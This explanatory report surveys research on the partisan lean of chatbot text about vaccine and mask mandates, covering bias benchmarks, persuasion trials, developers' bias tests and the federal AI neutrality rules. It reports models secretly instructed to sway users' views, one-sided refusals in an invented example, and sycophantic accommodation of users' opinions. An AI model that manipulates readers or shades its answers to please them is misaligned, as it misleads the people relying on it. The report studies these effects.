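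Vaccine mandates were one of the nine topics. The left-wing text described vaccine requirements as essential for public health, and the right-wing text called for medical decisions to remain personal choices. In the version with sample questions, one question was whether governments should be able to require vaccines for public school. Vaccine mandates therefore helped set the leaning, and Bianchi and colleagues report no separate result for them. The experiment suggests that a few answers about subjects such as vaccines and guns can change a model's later output on economic policy.

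The size of the change depends heavily on the measure. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" is 52% after the left-wing introduction and 48% after the right-wing one, on all 100 questions about personal freedom. The number of questions where "yes" is the most likely answer falls from 100 to zero, while the average probability changes by only four percentage points. Something like this seems to have happened with the system prompts, because even the models whose most likely answers changed the most showed a much weaker change in average probability.

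Reversing the questions exposed a more serious problem. In the original questions, "yes" always favored more freedom. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote them so that "yes" favored less freedom, which should have reversed the effect of the introductions. The effect did reverse for Gemma and the GPT-5 models, but most of the others moved in the wrong direction, and by more than they had in the original test.

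The researchers suspect that the models' training data included similar questionnaires. A general tendency to answer "yes" after one of the introductions could also push answers the wrong way, but it doesn't fit the sizes of the shifts. Suppose the left-wing introduction adds 5 "yes" answers for political reasons and 10 because of this tendency. The total then rises by 15 on the original questions and by 5 on the reversed ones, where the political effect alone would lower it by 5. In this example, the shift in the wrong direction is smaller than the original shift, whereas the experiment found it to be larger. Perhaps the rewriting changed more than the direction of the questions.

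Writing paired questions that are true opposites is hard. In a sample pair on same-sex marriage, one question was whether couples should have a legal right to marry and the other was whether religious institutions should be able to refuse to perform the ceremony, and many people would say "yes" to both.

Bianchi and colleagues then combined both kinds of question and tested larger models in six languages. The two GPT-5 models still adapted to the leaning on both economic and personal questions in every language. Most of the others adapted only a little, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly adapted at all in English. For those models, a shift measured with questions that all point the same way is weak evidence of a change in political position.

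Vaccine mandates also complicate a test of freedom, because the left usually defends personal choice against the government on abortion, but the right does so on vaccine and mask mandates. A model that had learned only that the left favors personal freedom would reverse the parties' positions on both mandates.

### Three thousand nine hundred ways to ask for a text

Röttger and colleagues based their test on what people actually ask chatbots to write, rather than on questionnaires. They began with 1.77 million opening messages from real conversations, used GPT-4 to find the political ones and grouped these by subject. After discarding spam and other unsuitable groups, they had 212 issues. Four graduate students then turned real writing requests into 3,916 templates by replacing the subject with a blank. They kept the users' spelling mistakes and odd requests, including one for "a very bad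 and chaotic rap".

Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". All the combinations make about 2.49 million prompts. The researchers used 1,000 of the templates, or 636,000 prompts, to test ten models, including GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek V3. The models wrote more than 25 million texts.

Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted the texts into six categories: only for, mostly for, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, and refusal. "Mostly" means that the text overwhelmingly takes one side but briefly mentions the other. The lead author labeled 900 of the texts by hand to check the sorting. Of the 712 he had placed on a side, Llama put only five on the opposite side. It was less reliable with neutral texts, placing 34 of 157 on a side, and 39 of 93 in an earlier check of 500 texts.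 The results may therefore overstate how often models take sides, but the side they report should rarely be wrong.

With the neutral framing, every model had a clear default stance on more than 70% of the issues, ranging from 156 issues for Llama 3.1 8B to 180 for GPT-4o mini. A model had a clear default stance on an issue if at least half its texts on that issue fell into the same category. The table shows the largest model from each family.

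| Model | Issues with a clear stance | For | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 180 | 67 | 69 | 44 |
| Grok 3 mini | 174 | 59 | 78 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 171 | 62 | 76 | 33 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 171 | 67 | 65 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 160 | 58 | 62 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 159 | 50 | 63 | 46 |

The 70% figure counts consistent neutrality as a clear stance. Depending on the model, most texts took one side in the same way on between 91 and 111 of the 212 issues, or 43% to 52%. Some of those stances are uncontroversial, because 25 of the issues concern crime or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, which almost everyone would want a model to oppose. GPT-4o mini also took a side on at least 86 of the other 187 issues.

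GPT-4o mini was most consistently neutral on subjects such as the ethics of abortion. It was most favorable toward gender diversity, helping the homeless, environmental sustainability, reducing carbon emissions and gender-inclusive language. Americans disagree about several of these. Röttger and colleagues do not single out any issue about vaccines or masks for discussion, so their results bear on the two COVID-19 issues only as part of a general pattern.

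The researchers designed the test so that others could add issues, and adding vaccine and mask mandates would take little computation. They found that 250 templates with one text each gave nearly the same results as 1,000 templates with five. At that smaller size, testing four proposals (COVID-19 vaccine mandates, mask mandates and ending each of them) in three framings would take 3,000 prompts per model. Including opposing proposals would guard against the generally positive tone that affected GPT-3's answers about schools.

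### Asking for the other side

The positive and negative framings measure how well a model follows instructions to take a side. GPT-4o mini consistently took the requested side on 167 issues with positive prompts and 197 with negative ones. The weakest models did so in about 59% of all cases. Most models often mentioned the opposing view without being asked to.

Across issues, the more often models wrote purely favorable texts by default, the less often they wrote purely critical ones on request (a correlation of −0.58). Default and requested skew are therefore not entirely separate. A model that leans toward mask mandates by default can still argue well against them, but on average a stronger lean probably goes with a weaker or more hedged opposing case.

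Extreme issues probably explain part of the correlation, because a model that condemns racism by default will also readily condemn it on request. Measuring the correlation on issues that divide the parties would be useful. If it held for mask mandates, a person who asked for arguments on both sides could get a confident speech for one side and a speech full of concessions for the other.

### How similar are the models?

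Röttger and colleagues describe the models as strikingly similar. They compared the models' proportions of each kind of response using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 for identical proportions, 1 for no overlap). Averaged over all issues, the divergence between every pair of models was below 0.03.

That number makes the differences sound smaller than they may be. If one model supports a policy in 60% of its texts and opposes it in the rest, and another does the reverse, their divergence is

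$$0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.5}\approx 0.029$$

Most people would call a 20-point difference in support substantial. Models from the same family were much closer, with values below 0.01, so testing several sizes of Llama adds little independent evidence about models in general.

The two issues with the largest differences both concerned China. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek often wrote neutrally about the country's internet restrictions, while the other models were clearly negative. On China's political system, Qwen and DeepSeek took a positive stance more often than any other. A model's country of origin can therefore matter a great deal on particular subjects, even when its average results look typical.

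### Whose opinions are the texts closer to?

A favorable stance is not automatically a Democratic one. To compare models with parties, Röttger and colleagues used iSideWith, a website where visitors answer yes-or-no questions about policy. Twenty of its questions matched issues in the test. For each group of voters and each model, they calculated

$$\text{score}=\text{share in favor}-\text{share against}$$

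The models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. On same-sex marriage the models scored between 0.91 and 0.95, about the same as Democrats, while Republicans scored −0.24.

On eight issues, the models were more extreme than either party's voters. Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, with a score of −0.04, but the models scored around −0.5. So the models were closer to Democrats, but they didn't always match Democrats' views. Visitors to a political website may differ from other voters, and the 20 issues are not a representative sample of American politics.

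This method would give odd results for mask mandates. With the levels of support in the YouGov poll (91% of Democrats, 53% of Republicans and 71% of all registered voters), and everyone else opposed, the scores would be:

| Group or model | Score | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Republicans | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Model that matches all registered voters | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
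| Model that writes only balanced texts | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

A model that wrote only balanced texts would count as strongly Republican, and one that matched public opinion exactly would count as slightly Republican. Measuring skew by distance from each party works best when the parties are on opposite sides. On mask mandates, where both parties' scores are positive, a researcher should also report the share of texts on each side.

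The comparison also doesn't explain why models lean as they do. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models may support same-sex marriage because developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, rather than because Democrats support it. Models might similarly support vaccination because they were trained to follow medical evidence. In that case, a Democratic lean on both subjects would not be evidence of a single political cause.

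### Judgments by readers and by a newspaper

Researchers can ask people whether text seems slanted instead of having a program score it. One team had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, which produced 180,126 assessments. Nearly all the models seemed significantly left-leaning, even to many Democrats. Participants saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics.

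Democrats noticed the same lean as Republicans, which matters because Republicans might see bias in any text to their left, and the Democrats' ratings are much harder to explain that way. The team tested many topics and readers but not many wordings, since it used only one prompt template, as Röttger and colleagues point out in a comparison of earlier tests.

Models instructed to take a neutral stance gave more ambivalent answers, which readers judged to be more neutral. This suggests that the models' default lean is not fixed. The instruction also made Republicans modestly more interested in using the models.

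The researchers chose topics that mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle, and they caution that perceived slant is only one standard for judging a model. Their approach suits mask mandates fairly well, but not the question of whether vaccines are safe, because added ambivalence would make that answer less accurate.

A Washington Post test found a left lean in newer systems. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers from each chatbot that contained only left-leaning arguments:

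| Chatbot | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

The right-wing social network Gab says it built its chatbot, Arya, with "conservative principles", but Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other chatbot, but it still gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

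Most of these percentages are consistent with about 30 answers per chatbot. With that sample size, Claude and Grok would differ by a single answer, and each would have a margin of error of around 18 points. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to attribute to the small sample.

The measure also depends on the length and format of the answer. A chatbot that writes only a sentence or two has little room for a second side, while one that writes several paragraphs can add a token objection and avoid the "only left-leaning" category. In *IssueBench*, GPT-4o mini had a clear stance for or against on 111 issues. Its usual text was entirely one-sided on 36 of them and mostly one-sided on the other 75, so a test that counted only entirely one-sided texts would have missed about two-thirds of those stances.

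Presenting both sides is not always better. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only chatbot to offer an argument in favor. The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. The questions it describes cover subjects such as taxes, health insurance, the death penalty and transgender rights, not vaccines or masks.

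### Pandemic restrictions in a simulation and in two countries

*Simulated misuse of large language models and clinical credit systems*, a 2024 study led by James Anibal, is a more direct test of COVID-19 policy. According to the summary in *DeepSeek for healthcare* (Anibal, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026), models in a simulated pandemic considered mandates limiting people's freedom of movement based on factors such as vaccination status, and more than 70% recommended introducing them unconditionally.

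In the United States, support for such restrictions would count as the more Democratic position, so the result fits a left-leaning default. But the percentage is a share of models, not of texts or wordings, and models can closely resemble each other. The severity of the imagined pandemic also matters, because many Republicans might accept severe restrictions if an outbreak were deadly enough. Without answers from real Democrats and Republicans to the same scenario, nobody can tell how far the models' choices were from either party's.

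Anibal and colleagues interpret results like these as a preference for collective benefit over individual rights. That preference overlaps with the party divide on COVID-19, but a model's text could favor strong public-health powers without leaning left on taxes or abortion.

The researchers found that support for restrictions can also depend on which government imposed them. They asked three models whether China's zero-COVID policy had violated civil liberties, and asked a similar question about the American government's response.

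| Model | China's policy | U.S. response |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | Rejected the charge and praised the policy | Gave both sides and called the measures generally lawful |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Exp | Called the policy necessary and justified | Gave both sides and said liberties were restricted in practice |
| GPT-5 | Said that there were serious, repeated violations | Said that most measures were lawful but some were not |

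Some difference in the answers about each country is reasonable because their policies differed, and GPT-5's answers may reflect that. DeepSeek's pattern is harder to defend, because it gave arguments on both sides only when the question was about the United States. The table uses one answer per question, but the newer DeepSeek model also defended the Chinese state in its answers to ten further questions about health in China.

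DeepSeek's answers follow the interests of a government, which is a different kind of skew from a lean toward an American party. Someone who asked only about American restrictions or only about China would have missed this, because the answers about American restrictions look fairly balanced and those about China might suggest that DeepSeek favors strict pandemic measures in general.

### Do vaccines and masks fit the general pattern?

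Default text about COVID-19 probably leans Democratic, as it does on most American political issues. The default tweets in He and colleagues' study were closer in tone to liberals' tweets, and most models in the pandemic simulation endorsed strict mandates. But this evidence is thin, because the first result is about the tone of old models' tweets and the second is about an imagined outbreak. Neither shows how often a current chatbot would favor a mask mandate if simply asked for an essay.

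A model's answers about vaccine safety are a poor guide to its general partisan skew, because an accurate answer to a factual question is weak evidence of its politics. The same model could lean quite differently on vaccine mandates or on restricting unvaccinated people's movements.

A model's general political lean can be a poor guide to its answers about vaccines. In the Washington Post test, Grok 4.3 gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones, yet it was the furthest of Timoneda's six systems from the medical consensus on vaccine safety. Gemini was unusual in the Post test because it mostly avoided taking one side.

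The general pattern also limits what researchers can learn from COVID-19 alone. If models are closer to Democrats on 17 of 20 issues, a Democratic lean on mask mandates is expected, and finding it adds little. Researchers would learn more from a model that consistently leaned Republican on mask mandates, but they would still have to test other topics to find out whether it was conservative in general or only on masks.

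## Effects on readers and ways to reduce the skew

A Democratic lean in text about mask mandates is a bigger problem if it shifts readers' opinions. Researchers usually test this by having people talk with a model for a few minutes and then asking their opinions.

### Does slanted text change minds?

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared models that had hidden instructions to argue for a side with the same models instructed only to stay on topic. Their 1,523 American participants each considered four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, participants were randomly assigned to have either a three-minute conversation with a model or no conversation. The researchers chose models whose survey answers on that topic were especially liberal or especially conservative, and the hidden instructions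 told each model to argue for the side its answers favored.

| Conversation | Odds of choosing the conservative side, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Instruction to argue the conservative side | 2.16 |
| Instruction to argue the liberal side | 0.65 |
| Conservative-leaning model behaving naturally | 0.97 |
| Liberal-leaning model behaving naturally | 0.99 |

The baseline includes both people who had no conversation and people who talked to a model that presented both sides. A ratio of 1 means no effect. For someone who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either side, a ratio of 2.16 raises the chance of choosing the conservative side from 50% to 68%, and a ratio of 0.65 lowers it to 39%. The average effect was smaller because many people already lean firmly one way. Participants moved 10.6 percentage points further toward the model's side when the model was instructed to argue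 than they did in natural conversation.

The last two rows don't establish that a default lean is harmless, because a lean in survey answers may not carry over to conversation. In another part of the paper, a panel of three models judged six systems' responses to 883 political questions from real users and classified between 64% and 81% of each system's responses as neutral. The natural conversations may therefore have had no effect because they contained little slant. If so, the result is reassuring about ordinary chats, but less so about a chatbot that answers a question on mask mandates with arguments for only one side. The experiment also can't rule out a small effect that builds up over months of use.

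In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) chose topics that most people know little about, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them it might be biased. Democrats given the conservative version had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift toward the conservative position, compared with Democrats given the neutral version ($e^{0.98}$, where 0.98 is the regression coefficient). The liberal version moved Republicans toward the liberal position.

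Participants also acted as a mayor dividing money among four services, and revised their budgets after talking with the model. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for participants whose model favored the opposing party.

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
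| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

People who asked about the unfamiliar topics mostly used the model like a search engine, and in about 81% of their opening messages they asked what the topic was. On two topics that liberals tend to support, even the neutral version moved people in both parties in the liberal direction. The study had no group that went without a conversation, so some of that shift may come from learning anything at all about the topic. Still, default text probably influences readers more when they have no opinion yet. Almost all Americans now have an opinion on mask mandates, but many would not have had one in February 2020, and many will again have none when the next unfamiliar disease arrives.

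The two experiments differ on whether party affiliation limits a model's influence. In the larger one, participants changed their views less when the model's arguments opposed their own party. Aldahoul and colleagues had not predicted this result and want to see it replicated. Fisher and colleagues found that participants' views clearly shifted even when the model favored the other party. These results are compatible, since people can resist the other side's arguments and still change their views somewhat.

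In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested was more persuasive about immigration than a video of a human advocate, with an average effect of 0.203 scale points compared with 0.135 for the video. The comparison somewhat favored the models, because the video lasted at most a minute and viewers couldn't ask questions.

### Conversations about vaccines

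In an early study by Karinshak and colleagues (2023), people rated pro-vaccination messages written by GPT-3 as more effective than messages from the CDC. But a message that people rate highly may not change anyone's plans. The same caution applies to the ratings in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 550 people wrote replies to vaccine-skeptical posts. Writers with AI help rated their replies as more effective (about 6.0 to 6.2 out of 7, compared with 5.7 without help) but were no more willing to post them. Writers' political orientation did not predict their willingness to post.

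In the most relevant experiment on changing people's minds, reported in *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, 743 vaccine skeptics either had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT or read a fact sheet that rebutted myths. The conversation reduced intentions to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine by 4.3%, while the fact sheet's effect was below 1.9%. But both reduced agreement with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines by more than 6%, and neither significantly changed skepticism about vaccines as a whole. The effect on refusal intentions had diminished a month later.

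ChatGPT had its strongest effect on people who worried about whether vaccines work and a limited effect on people who distrusted institutions. This matters for the partisan gap because distrust of institutions was the most conservative reason for refusal in the GPT-3 experiment. A chatbot can answer questions about efficacy with trial results, but those results are less useful to someone who thinks the people who ran the trials are lying.

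Several larger trials concern the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, randomly assigned 1,297 parents to no message, government health materials, or one of two versions of GPT-4o that encouraged vaccination. The table gives each effect in standard deviations, relative to no message.

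| What parents saw | Effect on intention to vaccinate, immediately | Effect after 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government health materials | 0.53 | Modest |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | None detected |
| Chatbot, short conversational style | 0.33 | None detected |

None of the three increased the number of children that parents reported vaccinating. Parents in the chatbot groups were more likely to quit partway through, though the researchers adjusted for missing answers.

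*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* compared conversations with GPT-4 Turbo to a CDC brochure among 7,368 Americans in October 2025. On a 100-point scale, the conversations raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and the brochure raised them by 8.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. An AI fact-checker with web search rated 0.4% of the model's 15,559 claims as medically inaccurate. So a model can persuade people about vaccines while remaining accurate, at least when most of the evidence supports its position.

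The best evidence of an effect on behavior comes from China. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, 7.1% of parents who had access to a chatbot for two weeks got their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of those who received usual care. Two weeks of access is a much stronger intervention than one short chat, and it is easier to improve on usual care than on a good brochure.

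None of these trials reports a difference between Democrats and Republicans among its main findings. Sehgal and colleagues chose HPV partly because it is less politically polarized than COVID-19, which makes their results easier to interpret but less useful for this report.

### What happens when people expect bias

Readers may discount a chatbot if they think it favors the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change each person's mind over three rounds.

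Before the conversation, some participants read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party. The strongest version of the message added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It also included a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was more likely to dislike.

| Warning | Average change in the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
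|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | |
| Training data favors the other party | −0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | −0.86 | 28% |

The 28% figure has a margin of error from 16% to 40%. Among people who began with a strong mistaken belief, 34% of those who saw no warning fully reversed it, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. Participants who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so they weren't simply ignoring the model. The difference between Democrats and Republicans was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to measure it well.

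An earlier study by Fisher and colleagues found that people who noticed a model's bias were influenced just as much as people who didn't. This may differ from DiGiuseppe and Robison's result because Fisher and colleagues did not randomly assign who noticed the bias. People who noticed it may have read the answers more closely, and close reading could itself make the arguments more persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned warnings at random, so their study is better evidence that expecting bias weakens persuasion.

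Nobody in that experiment discussed vaccines, but if the proportional loss were the same for COVID-19 vaccines, a conversation that would have cut refusal intentions by 4.3% would cut them by about 3.1%. The loss could be larger, because people who refuse the vaccine often already distrust its sources. It could also be smaller, because a worry about side effects may have little to do with party. Even before any warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to suspect ChatGPT of bias against them, so some of the loss may already have happened.

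If a chatbot favors mask mandates in its default essays but answers questions about vaccine safety accurately, a true warning about its partisan bias could make Republicans doubt those answers. A general notice that AI systems may contain bias probably does less damage, because both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general notice did. A specific warning, such as "this chatbot tends to favor mandates", would be better because it gives readers no particular reason to doubt what the chatbot tells them about myocarditis. No experiment seems to have tested such a warning.

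### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for bias

Developers have an interest in appearing neutral, and two of them published tests for political bias in late 2025. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal version contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one contains the claim that the country "is being invaded".

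GPT-5 graded the responses from 0 to 1, with lower scores better, by looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 for bias, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias. Charged prompts produced more, and liberal ones had a larger effect than conservative ones.

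OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including those about recipes, homework and computer code, show signs of political bias. If, for illustration, one response in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of political responses could show bias under the same estimate. The estimate also depends on what counts as bias. In the Washington Post test, 80% of answers from the later GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, which is hard to reconcile with a rate near zero unless the two measures are very different.

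Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposing political sides. The tasks include writing persuasive essays, stories and jokes, and evaluating evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of responses for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded whether each response acknowledged opposing views and whether it was a refusal.

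| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. The grader was an Anthropic model, which could bias the results toward Anthropic's products, but its grades for even-handedness matched GPT-5's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. A more serious concern is that Claude ran with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be politically balanced, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Gemini still came first, but GPT-5 might have scored higher with the instructions that ChatGPT normally receives.

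The two tests measure different behavior. Most of Anthropic's prompt pairs request text that argues one side, so they mainly test requested skew, and a model could pass even if its default text leaned heavily to one side. OpenAI's neutral prompts test the default text, and its slanted prompts test accommodation, but only to a view expressed in a single message.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for a lack of transparency and calls for a shared standard that outsiders can check. The transparency criticism is more justified for OpenAI, which gives little detail about how it developed its prompts. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the test or add prompt pairs about masks.

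### A pair of essays about mask mandates

Suppose a tester asks a model 50 times for "a persuasive essay arguing that our county should require masks in stores", and 50 times for one arguing that it should not. The results below are invented, and every row after the first is an average per essay.

| Measure | For the mandate | Against the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Length | 610 words | 590 words |
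| Developed arguments | 5 | 5 |
| Sentences that concede something to the other side | 1 | 4 |
| Factual claims | 8 | 8 |
| Factual claims that evidence contradicts | 0 | 2 |

The model's essays for and against the mandate were equally developed, judging by their length and number of arguments. All four refusals were of requests to oppose the mandate, but a split this uneven would arise by chance about 12% of the time even if the model were equally likely to refuse either request. The skew is clearer in the hedging, because readers who want the case for a mandate get a confident speech, but the speech against it is apologetic.

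Hedging has to be compared within pairs of essays, because an average over all the essays would hide a difference between the two sides. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in 35% of responses, which could mean 35% on each side, or 10% on one side and 60% on the other. The worst imbalances should show up in the even-handedness score.

A high overall score can also hide a failure on one subject. Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs and averages nine per topic. If 94% pass, the 81 that fail could be every pair on nine topics. A model might therefore score 94% and still give lopsided answers every time someone asks about masks.

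The bottom row of the table would not affect any of Anthropic's three scores. The company lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but this test doesn't grade it, so someone would have to rate the claims separately. In the example, the essay against the mandate might falsely say that masks starve the wearer of oxygen, when an honest opponent could cite the inconclusive mask trials or appeal to freedom. The model would then have given the mandate's opponents a weaker case than they could have made, even though it wrote just as many words for them.

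Accuracy is harder to reconcile with even-handedness when a pair of prompts is about a fact. If one prompt asks for an argument that COVID-19 vaccination lowered older people's risk of death and the other for an argument that vaccination raised that risk, a model can't truthfully give equally strong evidence for both. A grader looking for similar strength of evidence would mark down truthful answers, and training on that score would push the model to exaggerate the weak case or understate the strong one. Testers can avoid much of this problem by pairing prompts about policies rather than facts.

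Checking each claim separately won't catch all skew, because a writer can mislead using only true facts. For example, an essay could list every known case of myocarditis after vaccination but leave out how many people received the vaccine. Li and colleagues cite research in which vaccine-skeptical posts without false claims had 46 times as much impact on skepticism as posts flagged as misinformation.

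Tests with a single message also miss most accommodation, as Anthropic acknowledges in describing its own as "single-turn". Here is how many concessions another imaginary model makes per essay after the user has chatted about masks for a few minutes:

| User's earlier messages | Essay for the mandate | Essay against the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Support mandates | 0 | 4 |
| Oppose mandates | 4 | 0 |

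A test with one message covers only the top row, where the model looks perfectly balanced. To find the skew, the tester has to vary the user's view and the requested side separately and compare all the combinations.

### Reducing the lean without losing accuracy

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to be neutral. Anthropic says that its system prompt can substantially, though not reliably, change Claude's political answers. Harrison (2025) reports that more users trusted the answers models gave when instructed to be neutral. Anthropic has also rewarded Claude during training for traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. That aim is sensible for mask mandates, but bad for vaccine safety if readers have come to regard the accurate answer as the liberal one.

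Some companies have instead tried to build chatbots that lean right. When Brookings gave Gab's Arya two political quizzes, it chose conservative answers to almost every question, although its answers to 42.5% of the questions varied between attempts. Yet in the Washington Post test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments far more often than right-leaning ones. The two tests may have used different versions of Arya, or Gab may have changed which option the model picks on a quiz without changing much of what it writes. Truth Social's chatbot scored on the left of both quizzes even though it cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, so changing a chatbot's sources evidently doesn't guarantee a change in its positions.

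Accommodation needs a different remedy, because a model can be polite about a user's view without adopting it. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, show that common tests don't distinguish the two. They had a model rewrite people's replies to requests for moral advice so that the replies acknowledged the other person's perspective but kept the same verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten replies scored as much more sycophantic. Participants preferred the rewritten replies and thought the advice seeker would be more likely to listen to them.

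Isley and colleagues also found that asking models to be more receptive can make them defer more to the user. Anchoring the model to its own independent judgment before it wrote the receptive reply avoided this. For vaccines, the model would first answer the safety question without knowing who was asking, then write a reply to the worried user that kept that answer. "It makes sense to ask about your son's heart, and myocarditis is a real but rare side effect" acknowledges the worry without changing any facts. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* similarly says that ChatGPT's personalization settings adjust how the model communicates the facts but "don’t change the facts". A multi-turn test could check whether that holds for a user who has spent ten messages attacking the CDC.

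### The federal neutrality rules

The United States government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. In July 2025, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

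Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a model may write a one-sided essay about mask mandates on request. The order covers only federal purchases and doesn't regulate what companies offer the public. However, a company might prefer to sell everyone the same model.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, turned the order into purchasing rules that December. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures, including a way for staff to report answers that break the rules. The guidance expires after two years unless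 OMB extends it, and it is not binding for national security systems.

| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| The policy on acceptable use | System prompts and content filters |
| A summary of the model, system or data | Results and methods of bias tests, such as prompt pairs |
| Guides for users | Changes made to satisfy foreign governments |
| A way to report biased answers | Changes made by a reseller |

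A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract, and the order requires it to pay for removing the model. But the guidance sets no passing score and does not require every vendor to submit a bias test. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Published tests rank the same companies so differently that a vendor could probably choose one that ranks it well.

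Agencies can follow both principles on vaccines if they apply truth-seeking to factual claims about vaccines and neutrality to the question of mandates. OMB accepts that one principle may matter more than the other for some uses, and gives the example of a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, where truth-seeking is likely to matter more.

Neither document mentions vaccines or explains what to do when an accurate answer strikes some users as partisan. That is likely to happen with COVID-19 vaccines, because the parties disagree so much about whether the vaccines are safe. Staff reports will partly reflect what staff already believe, and a vendor could make its model vaguer about vaccine safety to avoid complaints. The vaguer model might seem more neutral, but it would violate the truth-seeking principle if it implied uncertainty that the evidence doesn't support.

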